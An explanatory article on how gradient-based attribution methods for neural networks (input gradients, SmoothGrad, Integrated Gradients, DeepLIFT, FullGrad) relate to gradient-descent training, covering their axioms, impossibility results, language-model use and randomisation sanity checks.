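# How explanations of neural networks relate to gradient-based training

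## What do training and explanation each differentiate?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns another list, such as one score for each object the photograph might show. A training program starts with random weights and changes them little by little so that the outputs on known examples come closer to the right answers. It finds the direction of each change by differentiating the error with respect to every weight. People who want to know why a trained network gave a particular answer often differentiate the network's output with respect to its input instead, and read a large derivative as a sign that the input feature mattered.

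Computers calculate the derivatives used in training and in explanation with the same algorithm, but it is harder to establish whether the two are related more deeply. An explanation made of derivatives might reflect how the network learned, only the function it ended up computing, or neither.

### How gradient descent trains a network

Write the network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights together. Most networks consist of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, for instance the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. A classifier's last layer usually stops at the sums. These raw scores, one per class, are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by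 the total:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Softmax turns logits of 4 and 5 into probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. It gives the same probabilities for logits of 104 and 105, because it depends only on the differences between logits.

The loss ℓ measures how wrong the output is on one example. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, which comes to 0.31 in the case above if the second class is correct. The training loss L(θ) averages ℓ over the training examples. For a straight-line fit one could set the derivative of L to zero and solve for the best weights. Alasmary (2026), in *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm*, shows why this fails for a network: the weights sit inside nested non-linear functions, and no algebraic formula separates them out. It is still easy to evaluate the derivative at the current weights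 and take a small step downhill, which is gradient descent:

θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, and ∇_θ L is a parameter gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, with the inputs held fixed. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples instead of the whole set. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow the smooth path dθ/dt = −∇_θ L. Practitioners often add weight decay, a penalty λ‖θ‖² on the squared size of the weights. This adds a multiplication of every weight by 1 − 2ηλ to each update, so a weight that does nothing to reduce the loss shrinks towards zero.

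### How derivatives came into use as explanations

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score meant to measure how much it mattered to a prediction. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a network and an input with d features and returns d importance scores. It also notes that infinitely many sets of scores fit unless one imposes further conditions, because there are d unknown scores and only one prediction to divide among them. Training data attribution instead gives a score to each training example.

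The input gradient is the oldest and simplest candidate for a feature attribution in this family. It is the derivative of the output with respect to the input features, with the weights held fixed. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed it for classifiers of any kind. For a two-class problem, the paper defines the explanation of a decision as the gradient of the predicted class probability. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how fast.

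From the start, gradients were used to explain models that had not been trained by gradient descent. The examples Baehrens and colleagues used were not neural networks, and one was a nearest-neighbour rule, which classifies a flower by looking up the most similar flowers in a stored list. Such a rule has no useful derivative, so they fitted a smooth substitute to its answers and differentiated the substitute. On the standard set of 150 irises, the resulting vectors distinguished two reasons why a flower was not *Iris versicolor*. The petals of *Iris setosa* were too small in area, and those of *Iris virginica* were too large.

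Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep networks for photographs. They started from the linear score wᵀx + b, where the size of each weight measures how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the coefficients of that function are the input gradient. They took the absolute value of each coefficient, kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and displayed the result as a saliency map. They then used the maps to start a segmentation procedure, which located objects with a top-5 error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The winner's error was 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on image labels, without object locations. The result is good evidence that this network's input gradients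 carried information about position, but weaker evidence that the highlighted pixels decided the score.

The method remains in textbooks. A large gradient at a pixel means that a small change to that pixel would move the score more than an equally small change to most other pixels would. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) makes a broader claim, describing such a pixel as one that the network is "looking at". Successors to the method, such as Integrated Gradients, average or rescale input gradients to describe more than the effect of small changes.

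### One backward pass, two gradients

Backpropagation, the algorithm behind both kinds of derivative, is the chain rule applied from the output backwards. A single layer is enough to show how the two come apart. Let the layer compute z = Wx, so that z_j = Σ_k W_jk x_k, and let δ = ∂ℓ/∂z be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The loss depends on W and on x only through z. The chain rule therefore gives

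∂ℓ/∂W_jk = δ_j x_k  and  ∂ℓ/∂x_k = Σ_j W_jk δ_j

or, in matrix form,

∂ℓ/∂W = δxᵀ  and  ∂ℓ/∂x = Wᵀδ.

The parameter gradient δxᵀ has the same shape as W, and the input gradient Wᵀδ has the same shape as x. In a deeper network, the same formulas hold at every layer, with the activations from the layer below in place of x. Neural Networks and Deep Learning's *How the backpropagation algorithm works* describes multiplication by Wᵀ as moving the error backward through the network. Multiplying Wᵀδ by the slope of the activation function gives the δ of the layer below, and the calculation repeats. The input has no activation function, so Wᵀδ is the input gradient there. Training doesn't need this last product, because no weights lie below the input, but computing it takes only one more matrix multiplication.

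Take numbers. Let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), and let x = (2, 1). The logits are z = (4, 5), with probabilities 0.27 and 0.73. Suppose that the second class is correct. For softmax followed by cross-entropy, δ is the vector of probabilities minus the vector of correct answers, so δ = (0.27, 0.73) − (0, 1) = (0.27, −0.27). Then:

- The parameter gradient δxᵀ has the rows (0.54, 0.27) and (−0.54, −0.27).
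- The input gradient Wᵀδ is (−0.54, 0.81).

A step of gradient descent with learning rate 0.1 subtracts a tenth of the matrix from W and raises the probability of the correct class on this example from 0.73 to 0.78. The vector describes how the loss changes when the weights stay fixed and the input changes instead. Raising the first feature slightly would lower the loss, and raising the second slightly would increase it.

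Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used the shared pass to speed up adversarial training, which makes a classifier harder to fool by training it on images with small alterations that raise the loss. Finding these alterations requires input gradients, and the usual procedure runs several extra backward passes to get them. Shafahi and colleagues took both gradients from each pass, updating the weights to lower the loss and the images to raise it. They replayed each batch several times so that the alterations could build up. Training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, took 785 minutes with eight replays per batch, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for the usual seven-step adversarial procedure.

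Explanations, however, usually differentiate a logit or a probability, and rarely the loss, so a different vector replaces δ in the backward pass. For the second logit, that vector is (0, 1). The input gradient is then Wᵀ(0, 1), the second row of W, which is (3, −1), and the first feature has the larger entry in absolute value. For the probability of the second class, the vector is the derivative of softmax, about (−0.20, 0.20). The input gradient becomes (0.39, −0.59), and the second feature has the larger entry, although the network and the input are the same. The results differ because the probability of a class also depends on the scores of the other classes. Simonyan and colleagues chose logits because a fall in those other scores can be enough to raise the probability. *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on attribution by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), allows either choice, so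 an attribution map is hard to interpret without knowing which quantity its maker differentiated.

### What the training loss leaves open

In the worked example, both gradients contain the factor δ. The parameter gradient multiplies it by the input, and the input gradient multiplies it by the weight matrix W. If W is replaced by a matrix V with rows (1, 2) and (0, 5), the logits at x = (2, 1) are still 4 and 5. The parameter gradient is therefore unchanged, but the input gradient now depends on V instead of W.

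| At x = (2, 1) | Matrix W | Matrix V |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (4, 5) | (4, 5) |
| Loss | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Parameter gradient | rows (0.54, 0.27), (−0.54, −0.27) | the same |
| Input gradient of the loss | (−0.54, 0.81) | (0.27, −0.81) |
| Input gradient of the second logit | (3, −1) | (0, 5) |

Gradient descent would apply the same update to W and V on this example. But the input gradients of the loss for W and V have opposite signs in both entries, and the second logit depends on the first feature in only one of the two cases.

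One training example is not enough to fix four weights, so the input gradients can still vary. A second example with known logits, at an input that is not a multiple of (2, 1), would fix all four weights and therefore the input gradients. Large networks can retain this freedom with many more examples. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper, proves this for two-layer ReLU networks with very many hidden units, provided that the training inputs are sufficiently separated. Under gradient flow from random starting weights, such a network can fit any prescribed outputs at those inputs and, at the same time, any prescribed slopes in chosen directions. Correct outputs at the training points are therefore compatible with almost any slopes there. The theorem does not establish which slopes a network acquires when training prescribes only the outputs.

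The loss in ordinary training penalises wrong outputs at the training inputs but has no term for the input gradient. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a method that adds such terms, penalising the difference between the network's derivatives with respect to its input and those of the target function. This method requires the target function's derivatives, which labelled photographs do not provide.

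A network's outputs constrain its slopes indirectly. If the outputs are correct at two neighbouring inputs, the average slope along the line between them must equal the difference in output divided by the distance, but the slope can still vary a good deal along the way. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, tracking the derivative of the class score with respect to a single pixel along a path from one photograph to a copy with random noise too faint for a person to notice. The derivative fluctuated strongly, although the classifier gave the correct class at every step. This example covers only one pixel in one image, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The paper remarks that typical training techniques give no reason to expect derivatives to vary smoothly, and the form of the loss supports this.

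### What an explanation could be faithful to

Nielsen and colleagues require an explanation to be an accurate proxy for the model's decision-making process. This could mean accuracy about at least three things: the function the model computes on realistic data, the function it computes on all possible inputs, or the process that produced its weights.

Realistic data fill very little of the space of possible inputs. A colour image 224 pixels square is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, and a random list of that length looks like static. Researchers call the thin region where realistic data lie the data manifold. A manifold is a curved surface, possibly with many dimensions, that looks flat from close up. The data manifold is an idealisation, since real photographs do not lie exactly on any such surface. Directions that lead out of the region are called off-manifold. Adding faint static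 to a photograph moves it off the manifold, whereas changing the lighting produces another plausible photograph.

A small example shows how the three kinds of faithfulness differ. Suppose two thermometers always agree, so x₁ = x₂ in every realistic record, and the correct output is the temperature. The functions x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 all give the correct output on such data, but their input gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½).

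The three functions are identical on realistic data, so they deserve the same explanation if the aim is to describe their behavior there. The only relevant property of their gradients is then the rate of change along the manifold, where both readings rise together. For all three functions, the output rises by one degree for each degree the readings rise. How a gradient divides that degree between the thermometers matters only off the manifold, where the readings differ.

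If the aim is to describe the function on all inputs, the split is what matters. An engineer can use it to see which thermometer can break without spoiling the output. The input gradient gives the right answer here because these functions are linear. For a curved function, it would be exact only for very small changes in the input.

Baehrens and colleagues found an early example of the difference between these two aims in a support vector machine, a classifier that scores an input by its similarity to stored examples. It was trained on one cluster of points per class along a line. Beyond the outermost points of a cluster, the score falls back towards zero because no examples are near. Past the positive cluster, for instance, the derivative points back towards the data, which wrongly suggests that moving further from the negative cluster makes the positive class less likely. The derivative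 describes the score function correctly, but it misleads anyone who wants to know how class membership depends on the feature. The same difficulty affects checking an attribution by deleting the features it ranks highest. Wang and colleagues note that deletion itself introduces noise, so the score may fall because an important feature is gone or because the damaged image is unusual.

Whether an explanation is faithful to the process that produced the weights is a separate question. On the thermometer records, gradient descent from zero weights reaches (½, ½), because the two entries of each input are equal and so every update changes both weights by the same amount. Starting from (½, −½), the same updates lead to (1, 0). An engineer could also have typed in either pair of weights. For a given pair, the input gradient is the same however the weights were produced, so their history cannot be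 determined from it alone. Explaining that history requires information beyond the finished function, such as the starting weights, the training examples or the parameter gradients during training.

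## What do attribution methods guarantee about the function they explain?

The input gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature. Most later methods aim instead to measure how much each feature contributed to the output as a whole. Their inventors often defend them with axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have. A proof that a method satisfies an axiom holds for every network it covers, regardless of how the network was trained.

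### From sensitivity to contribution

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts invested in two assets. The input gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra pound would grow more in the second asset. But if the investor puts 100 pounds into the first asset and 5 into the second, they contribute 105 and 50 pounds, so most of the capital comes from the first. Ancona and colleagues call scores like the gradient local and scores like these contributions global.

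Gradient × input extends the second calculation to networks. It gives feature i the score x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, which in a linear model is exactly the feature's term in the sum. It produces sharper maps on images, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. It also gives every zero-valued pixel a score of zero, so if zero encodes black, the map never highlights a black ball on a white background.

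SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced, stays with local sensitivity but averages it over a neighbourhood. It adds random Gaussian noise ε to the input n times and averages the input gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇_x f(x + ε_k)

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of f at noisy copies of the input. Because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average, this estimates the input gradient of a blurred version of f, f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], rather than of f itself. Here ε is noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with σ at 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye because the correct maps were unknown. Blurring can remove real detail, so a cleaner map may describe the original network less accurately.

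Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages gradients along a line instead. The user chooses a baseline x′ to represent the absence of the features, such as a black image. The score is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope in direction i along the straight line from baseline to input, and the factor in front is the change in feature i along that line. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

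Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units below in proportion to what they fed into it. DeepLIFT does the same with differences from a baseline. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common variant of each amounts to backpropagation with one substitution. Let φ be a unit's activation function, z the unit's input, and z′ its input when the network receives the baseline. Backpropagation multiplies by the slope φ′(z) at every unit. The variant called ε-LRP multiplies by φ(z)/z, and DeepLIFT by (φ(z) − φ(z′))/(z − z′). At the input layer, ε-LRP then multiplies the result by the input value x_i, and DeepLIFT by x_i − x′_i, where x′_i is the baseline value.

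For a ReLU, φ(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, so ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient × input on ReLU networks. A sigmoid equals ½ at z = 0, so the ratio becomes very large near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP no longer gave meaningful maps with sigmoids.

### The saturation example

Sundararajan and colleagues required attribution methods to satisfy an axiom they called sensitivity, which says that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero score. The input gradient violates this axiom on a network with a single ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x receives a score of zero, even though changing x from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

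On the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. Integrated Gradients multiplies this by the distance, 2, and gets 1. DeepLIFT gets the same result using only the two endpoints. The ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the output changes by ½ as much as the input. The weights on either side of the ReLU are both −1 and multiply to 1, so multiplying ½ by the distance again gives 1.

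| Method | Score for feature i | Score at x = 2, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | ∂f/∂x_i | 0 |
| Gradient × input | x_i · ∂f/∂x_i | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | average of ∂f/∂x_i over noisy copies | 0.02 |
| ε-LRP | x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, with φ(z)/z for each slope | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, with (φ(z) − φ(z′))/(z − z′) for each slope | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | (x_i − x′_i) · average of ∂f/∂x_i on the line | 1 |

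The zeros are correct as measures of local sensitivity, since a small change in x at x = 2 does not change the output, but they are wrong as measures of how much x contributes to the output.

### Completeness and its conditions

Integrated Gradients returns exactly 1 here because it satisfies completeness, which requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′). To derive this, follow the output along the line by defining g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)). The chain rule gives

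g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′) on the left and Σ_i IG_i on the right.

For the integration step, Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that f is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase function rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. Their corrected theorem requires f to be Lipschitz, meaning that the output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and to have a derivative at almost every point of the path itself. ReLU networks meet the first condition but can fail the second. For example, a ReLU network can compute max(x₁, x₂), which has no derivative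 where x₁ = x₂, and the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on that line.

DeepLIFT was also designed to be complete, but Ancona and colleagues show that it loses this property when a network multiplies activations together. Their example is h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), which rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (2, 1). Their formulation of DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2, whereas Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 0.75 and x₂ a score of 0.25, for a total of 1.

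Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Shapley-value attribution, usually used in the form called SHAP, divides it differently from Integrated Gradients. It switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages over all orders of switching. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller value along the whole line, while the Shapley calculation gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Their practical objection is that the Shapley calculation requires a lot of computation, since n features have n! orders, so software has to use a sample or an approximation.

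Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that Integrated Gradients was in a sense the only reasonable choice. They argued that only path methods, which integrate gradients along some path from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and two further axioms. The first, linearity, requires that attributions of a weighted sum of functions be the same weighted sum of their attributions. The second requires that a feature the function ignores receive zero attribution. They added that the straight line, which Integrated Gradients uses, is the only path that always treats interchangeable features equally.

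Neither claim is correct as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, trace the first to an economics theorem about dividing costs, which covers only functions that never decrease. Neural networks can decrease, and when such functions are included, a path that doubles back on itself satisfies the axioms even though the claim rules it out. The result holds if an extra axiom forbids negative scores for functions that never decrease. Lerma and Lucas refute the second claim with a family of paths that are straight when the two features have equal values and curved otherwise, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives another counterexample. Lerma and Lucas still see no reason to abandon the straight line, since it is the simplest path that works, though simplicity is a weaker argument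 for it than uniqueness would be.

### What implementation invariance implies about training

Implementation invariance is the axiom most directly relevant to training. It requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, even if their weights differ. Input gradients satisfy it because a derivative depends only on the function. Gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are computed from input gradients, so they satisfy it too. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the axiom by noting that training may reach different weights for the same function, depending for instance on the starting weights. They consider it undesirable for the explanation to depend on which weights training reaches.

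The smallest example is v · ReLU(wx). The weights w = 1, v = 1 and the weights w = 2, v = ½ give the same function, with slope 1 for positive x. All the invariant methods therefore give the two networks the same explanation, but gradient descent changes them differently. At x = 1, the gradient of the output with respect to (w, v) is (1, 1) for the first pair and (½, 2) for the second. A gradient step that raises this output with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the slope to 1.21 in the first network and to about 1.44 in the second, so their explanations then differ.

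Training can affect an invariant method's attributions only through the function it produces. The order of the examples, the learning rate and the route through weight space matter only if they change the function's output on some input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. Scrambling a network's weights normally changes its function, so the invariance axiom is compatible with weight-randomisation tests, which require the attribution map to change after scrambling.

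DeepLIFT breaks the axiom. Consider two networks for non-negative inputs:

A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂)  and  B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂)

A and B agree everywhere on that domain, because the inner ReLU in B matters only when x₁ is below 1, and then both outputs are zero. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The DeepLIFT scores depend on how the network arranges the calculation. Training can influence this arrangement, but the scores reflect only the final arrangement of the weights and don't show how it came about.

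Even Integrated Gradients can violate implementation invariance in software when its path follows points where the function is not differentiable, such as the line x₁ = x₂ for max(x₁, x₂). A programmer can write this function as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) or as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). With the common convention that ReLU has slope zero at zero, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) yields scores of (0, 1) for the first version and (1, 0) for the second.

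### Why one score per feature is not enough

Input gradients and Integrated Gradients each have a property that the other lacks, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) argue in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that no map can have both. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function wᵀx + b within each one. Srinivas and Fleuret call a map weakly dependent on the input if, within a region, it depends only on w and b, not on x. The input gradient qualifies because it equals w.

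One version of completeness, looser than the usual one, requires only that some fixed rule recover the function's output from the attribution map and the input. Adding up the scores is one such rule. The input gradient does not meet even this requirement, because the functions x and x + 1 both have gradient 1, and no fixed rule can recover both outputs from the same gradient and input.

The general proof relies on the map containing fewer numbers than the function it explains. With D features, a region's linear function has D weights w and one bias b, while the map has only D numbers. If the map varies continuously with w and b, two different functions must therefore share a map. If that map is also constant throughout the region, the rule must return the same output for both functions at every point there, which contradicts their being different. The continuity assumption is necessary because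 a discontinuous map could interleave the digits of two numbers and store both in one, though no practical method does this. The theorem doesn't apply to ReLU networks without biases, because they satisfy f(x) = ∇_x f(x)ᵀx, so the gradient does determine the output for a given input.

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. Their function drops to zero elsewhere, which a ReLU network cannot reproduce exactly, but the continuous function x₁ + 3x₂ + 2ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2ReLU(x₂ − 1) matches it in both regions. From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives this continuous function scores of (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The function is 3x₁ + x₂ at all three points, so the output is always three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, yet the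 scores rank x₂ higher at the first point, tie at the second and rank x₁ higher at the third. The scores are correct totals for the path, but they don't show which feature the output is most sensitive to at the end of it. Lundstrom and colleagues found a related difficulty. For a common class of functions, a tiny change in the input can produce a disproportionate change in Integrated Gradients.

The remedy that Srinivas and Fleuret propose is to keep more numbers. If one multiplies the input and every bias in a ReLU network by the same positive k, the output is multiplied by k too. Differentiating f(kx; kb) = k f(x; b) with respect to k, and setting k = 1, gives

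f(x; b) = ∇_x f(x; b)ᵀx + ∇_b f(x; b)ᵀb

where b now stands for all the biases in the network. The full-gradient representation consists of the input gradient together with each bias multiplied by its own derivative. It is weakly dependent on the input, and it recovers the output exactly. In the saturation example at x = 2, the input gradient is zero and the whole output of 1 goes to the constant 1 in front of the ReLU. No baseline is necessary.

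Biases are trained parameters, so ∇_b f is part of the parameter gradient of the output. The decomposition therefore combines the kind of derivative used in explanation with some of the derivatives used in training. It is exact but not implementation invariant. The biases' total contribution, f(x) − ∇_x f(x)ᵀx, depends only on the function, but how it is divided among individual biases depends on how the network implements that function.

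To produce a map, Srinivas and Fleuret rescaled the bias terms of each convolutional layer to the size of the image and added them to gradient × input, a method they call FullGrad. The map has one score per pixel again, so the impossibility result applies to it. On ImageNet photographs, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the network's output less than doing the same with the other methods they compared. On a test with handwritten digits, FullGrad did poorly until they stopped taking absolute values. They recommend choosing the processing to suit the evaluation, so the maps that people look at depend on choices that the theorem doesn't cover.

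### Can a complete method answer a concrete question?

Completeness has a more serious weakness if the user wants to predict what the model will do. Take one feature, a baseline of 0, an input of 2 and two possible models:

f₁(x) = ReLU(x − 1)  and  f₂(x) = 2x − 3ReLU(x − 1)

The functions f₁ and f₂ both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method must give the feature a score of 1 for each. But near x = 2, f₁ has slope 1 and f₂ has slope −1. Someone who sees only the score therefore cannot tell whether raising the feature slightly would raise the output. If they guess "rising" with probability p, they will be right with probability p about f₁ and 1 − p about f₂.

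Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this problem is general. The proof requires a class of models rich enough to contain functions that have any given behaviour near the input and can be adjusted freely further away, a condition that neural networks easily meet. It also requires the baseline, or the distribution of baselines, to reach outside the neighbourhood in question, so that there is room for the adjustment. Linearity extends the proof to many features. When a function is a sum of one-feature terms, Integrated Gradients and SHAP score each feature from its own term, so one can adjust the terms separately. Under these conditions, no test based on the scores of a complete and linear method is guaranteed to beat random guessing about local behaviour. The same limit applies to identifying spurious features and to finding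 what a person could change to get a different decision.

This worst-case result shows that misleading pairs of models exist. It does not show that gradient descent tends to produce them, and Bilodeau and colleagues leave open whether the structure that training gives to real networks might make the scores more informative. Anyone who uses Integrated Gradients to predict a model's behaviour is relying on that structure, because the axioms alone do not justify the prediction. The plain input gradient, which fails the sensitivity axiom, answers the local question correctly for both f₁ and f₂.

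Their practical reply is to state the question and then test the model directly. In the example, evaluating each function at 1.9 and 2.1 shows that f₁ rises from 0.9 to 1.1 and f₂ falls from 1.1 to 0.9. For larger changes, one can sample the alterations of interest and count how often the output moves as expected. This can take many evaluations when the question involves combinations of features, whereas one backward pass gives all the slopes. A user who cannot say which change they have in mind cannot run this test, but then it is also unclear what they would learn from an attribution score.

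### Gradient attribution in language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens can't change by tiny amounts, so attribution methods can't differentiate with respect to them. They instead differentiate with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers the model first replaces it with. A token's score is then usually the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding.

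The methods have changed little. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Integrated Gradients as widely used for transformers, the architecture of current language models, and notes that SHAP can take too much computation for long text. *GrAInS* (2025) computes input gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on embeddings to find influential tokens, which it uses to steer the model's behaviour. In its tests, Integrated Gradients with a zero or masked embedding as the baseline gave the most reliable attributions. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes gradient × input and a gradient-based approximation to SHAP in a comparison across six models. The quantity explained there is typically the log-probability of a fixed response.

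Each token in a response depends on the ones the model generated before it. Grad-ELLM, a method from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), differentiates the logit of the next token at every step, combines the gradients with the model's attention weights and aggregates the results. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the steps in a graph, so that the attribution for a word in the prompt can include its influence on intermediate reasoning. The graph improved on step-by-step attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average, in tests on two question-answering datasets with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models.

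These comparisons alter the prompt according to the scores and measure how much the output changes. The Grad-ELLM paper identifies a flaw in some of these tests. If a token's score sets the probability of keeping it, a method with higher average scores keeps more of the prompt, and that alone can improve its result. The paper therefore controls how much text each method keeps.

Integrated Gradients remains complete when applied to embeddings. Its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the prompt and its output for the baseline, apart from errors in approximating the integral. But a baseline of zero vectors corresponds to no text, and neither do the points between it and the prompt, so the scores partly reflect the model's behaviour on inputs it never receives. DeepLIFT's guarantee is less secure because attention multiplies activations together, which can make the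 scores add up to the wrong total, as in the example where they added up to 2.

Implementation invariance holds only in a weaker form for language models. Suppose someone adds the same vector to every embedding in a model and inserts a first step that subtracts it. The model's output stays the same for every text, but gradient × input changes, and so does Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, because zero now represents a different point. The axiom only covers networks that give the same output for every embedding vector, which is a stronger condition than giving the same output for every text. Grad-ELLM can give different attributions even for networks that meet the stronger condition, because it uses attention weights from inside the model.

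Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorems for continuous inputs and claim, without proof, that the results extend to discrete ones. Still, users of language models usually ask what would happen if a word were missing or different, and a derivative at the current embedding gives no guarantee about a change that large. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) rejects gradient methods for this reason. It defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of stated interventions such as replacing a token with a mask.

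Occlusion masks or replaces tokens and directly measures the change in the model's output. It needs no gradients, only an extra run of the model for each token or group of tokens. Masking can still make the outputs unreliable if the model has never seen masked text, so *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires in its definition that training has prepared the model for the interventions.

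## Does an attribution map depend on what the network learned?

Occlusion checks an attribution map by changing the input. A complementary check keeps the input fixed and changes the network. If the map stays the same without the trained weights, it cannot explain the trained network's predictions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed why this check is needed by comparing attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output, even though an edge detector uses no trained model.

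### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The weight randomisation test computes a map for an image using the trained network, then replaces trained weights with random ones and computes the map for the same image again. In the cascading version, the replacement starts at the output layer and moves towards the input, so fewer trained layers remain at each stage.

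The label randomisation test compares the attribution maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels, which is possible only by memorising them, and these networks did no better than chance on new images. Gradient descent produced both networks in the comparison, so a difference between their maps reflects the relation between images and labels that the shuffling destroyed.

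They compared the maps with several measures. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the pixels when each map's pixels are ranked by score. It equals 1 if the two orders agree and is about 0 if they are unrelated. They calculated it both with signed scores and with absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches, and another measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. They tested Inception v3, a large classifier of ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

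The methods they tested include guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation calculates the input gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values.

| Method | After weight randomisation | After training on shuffled labels |
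|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, visible structure remains | Signs change, visible structure remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the digit still stands out |

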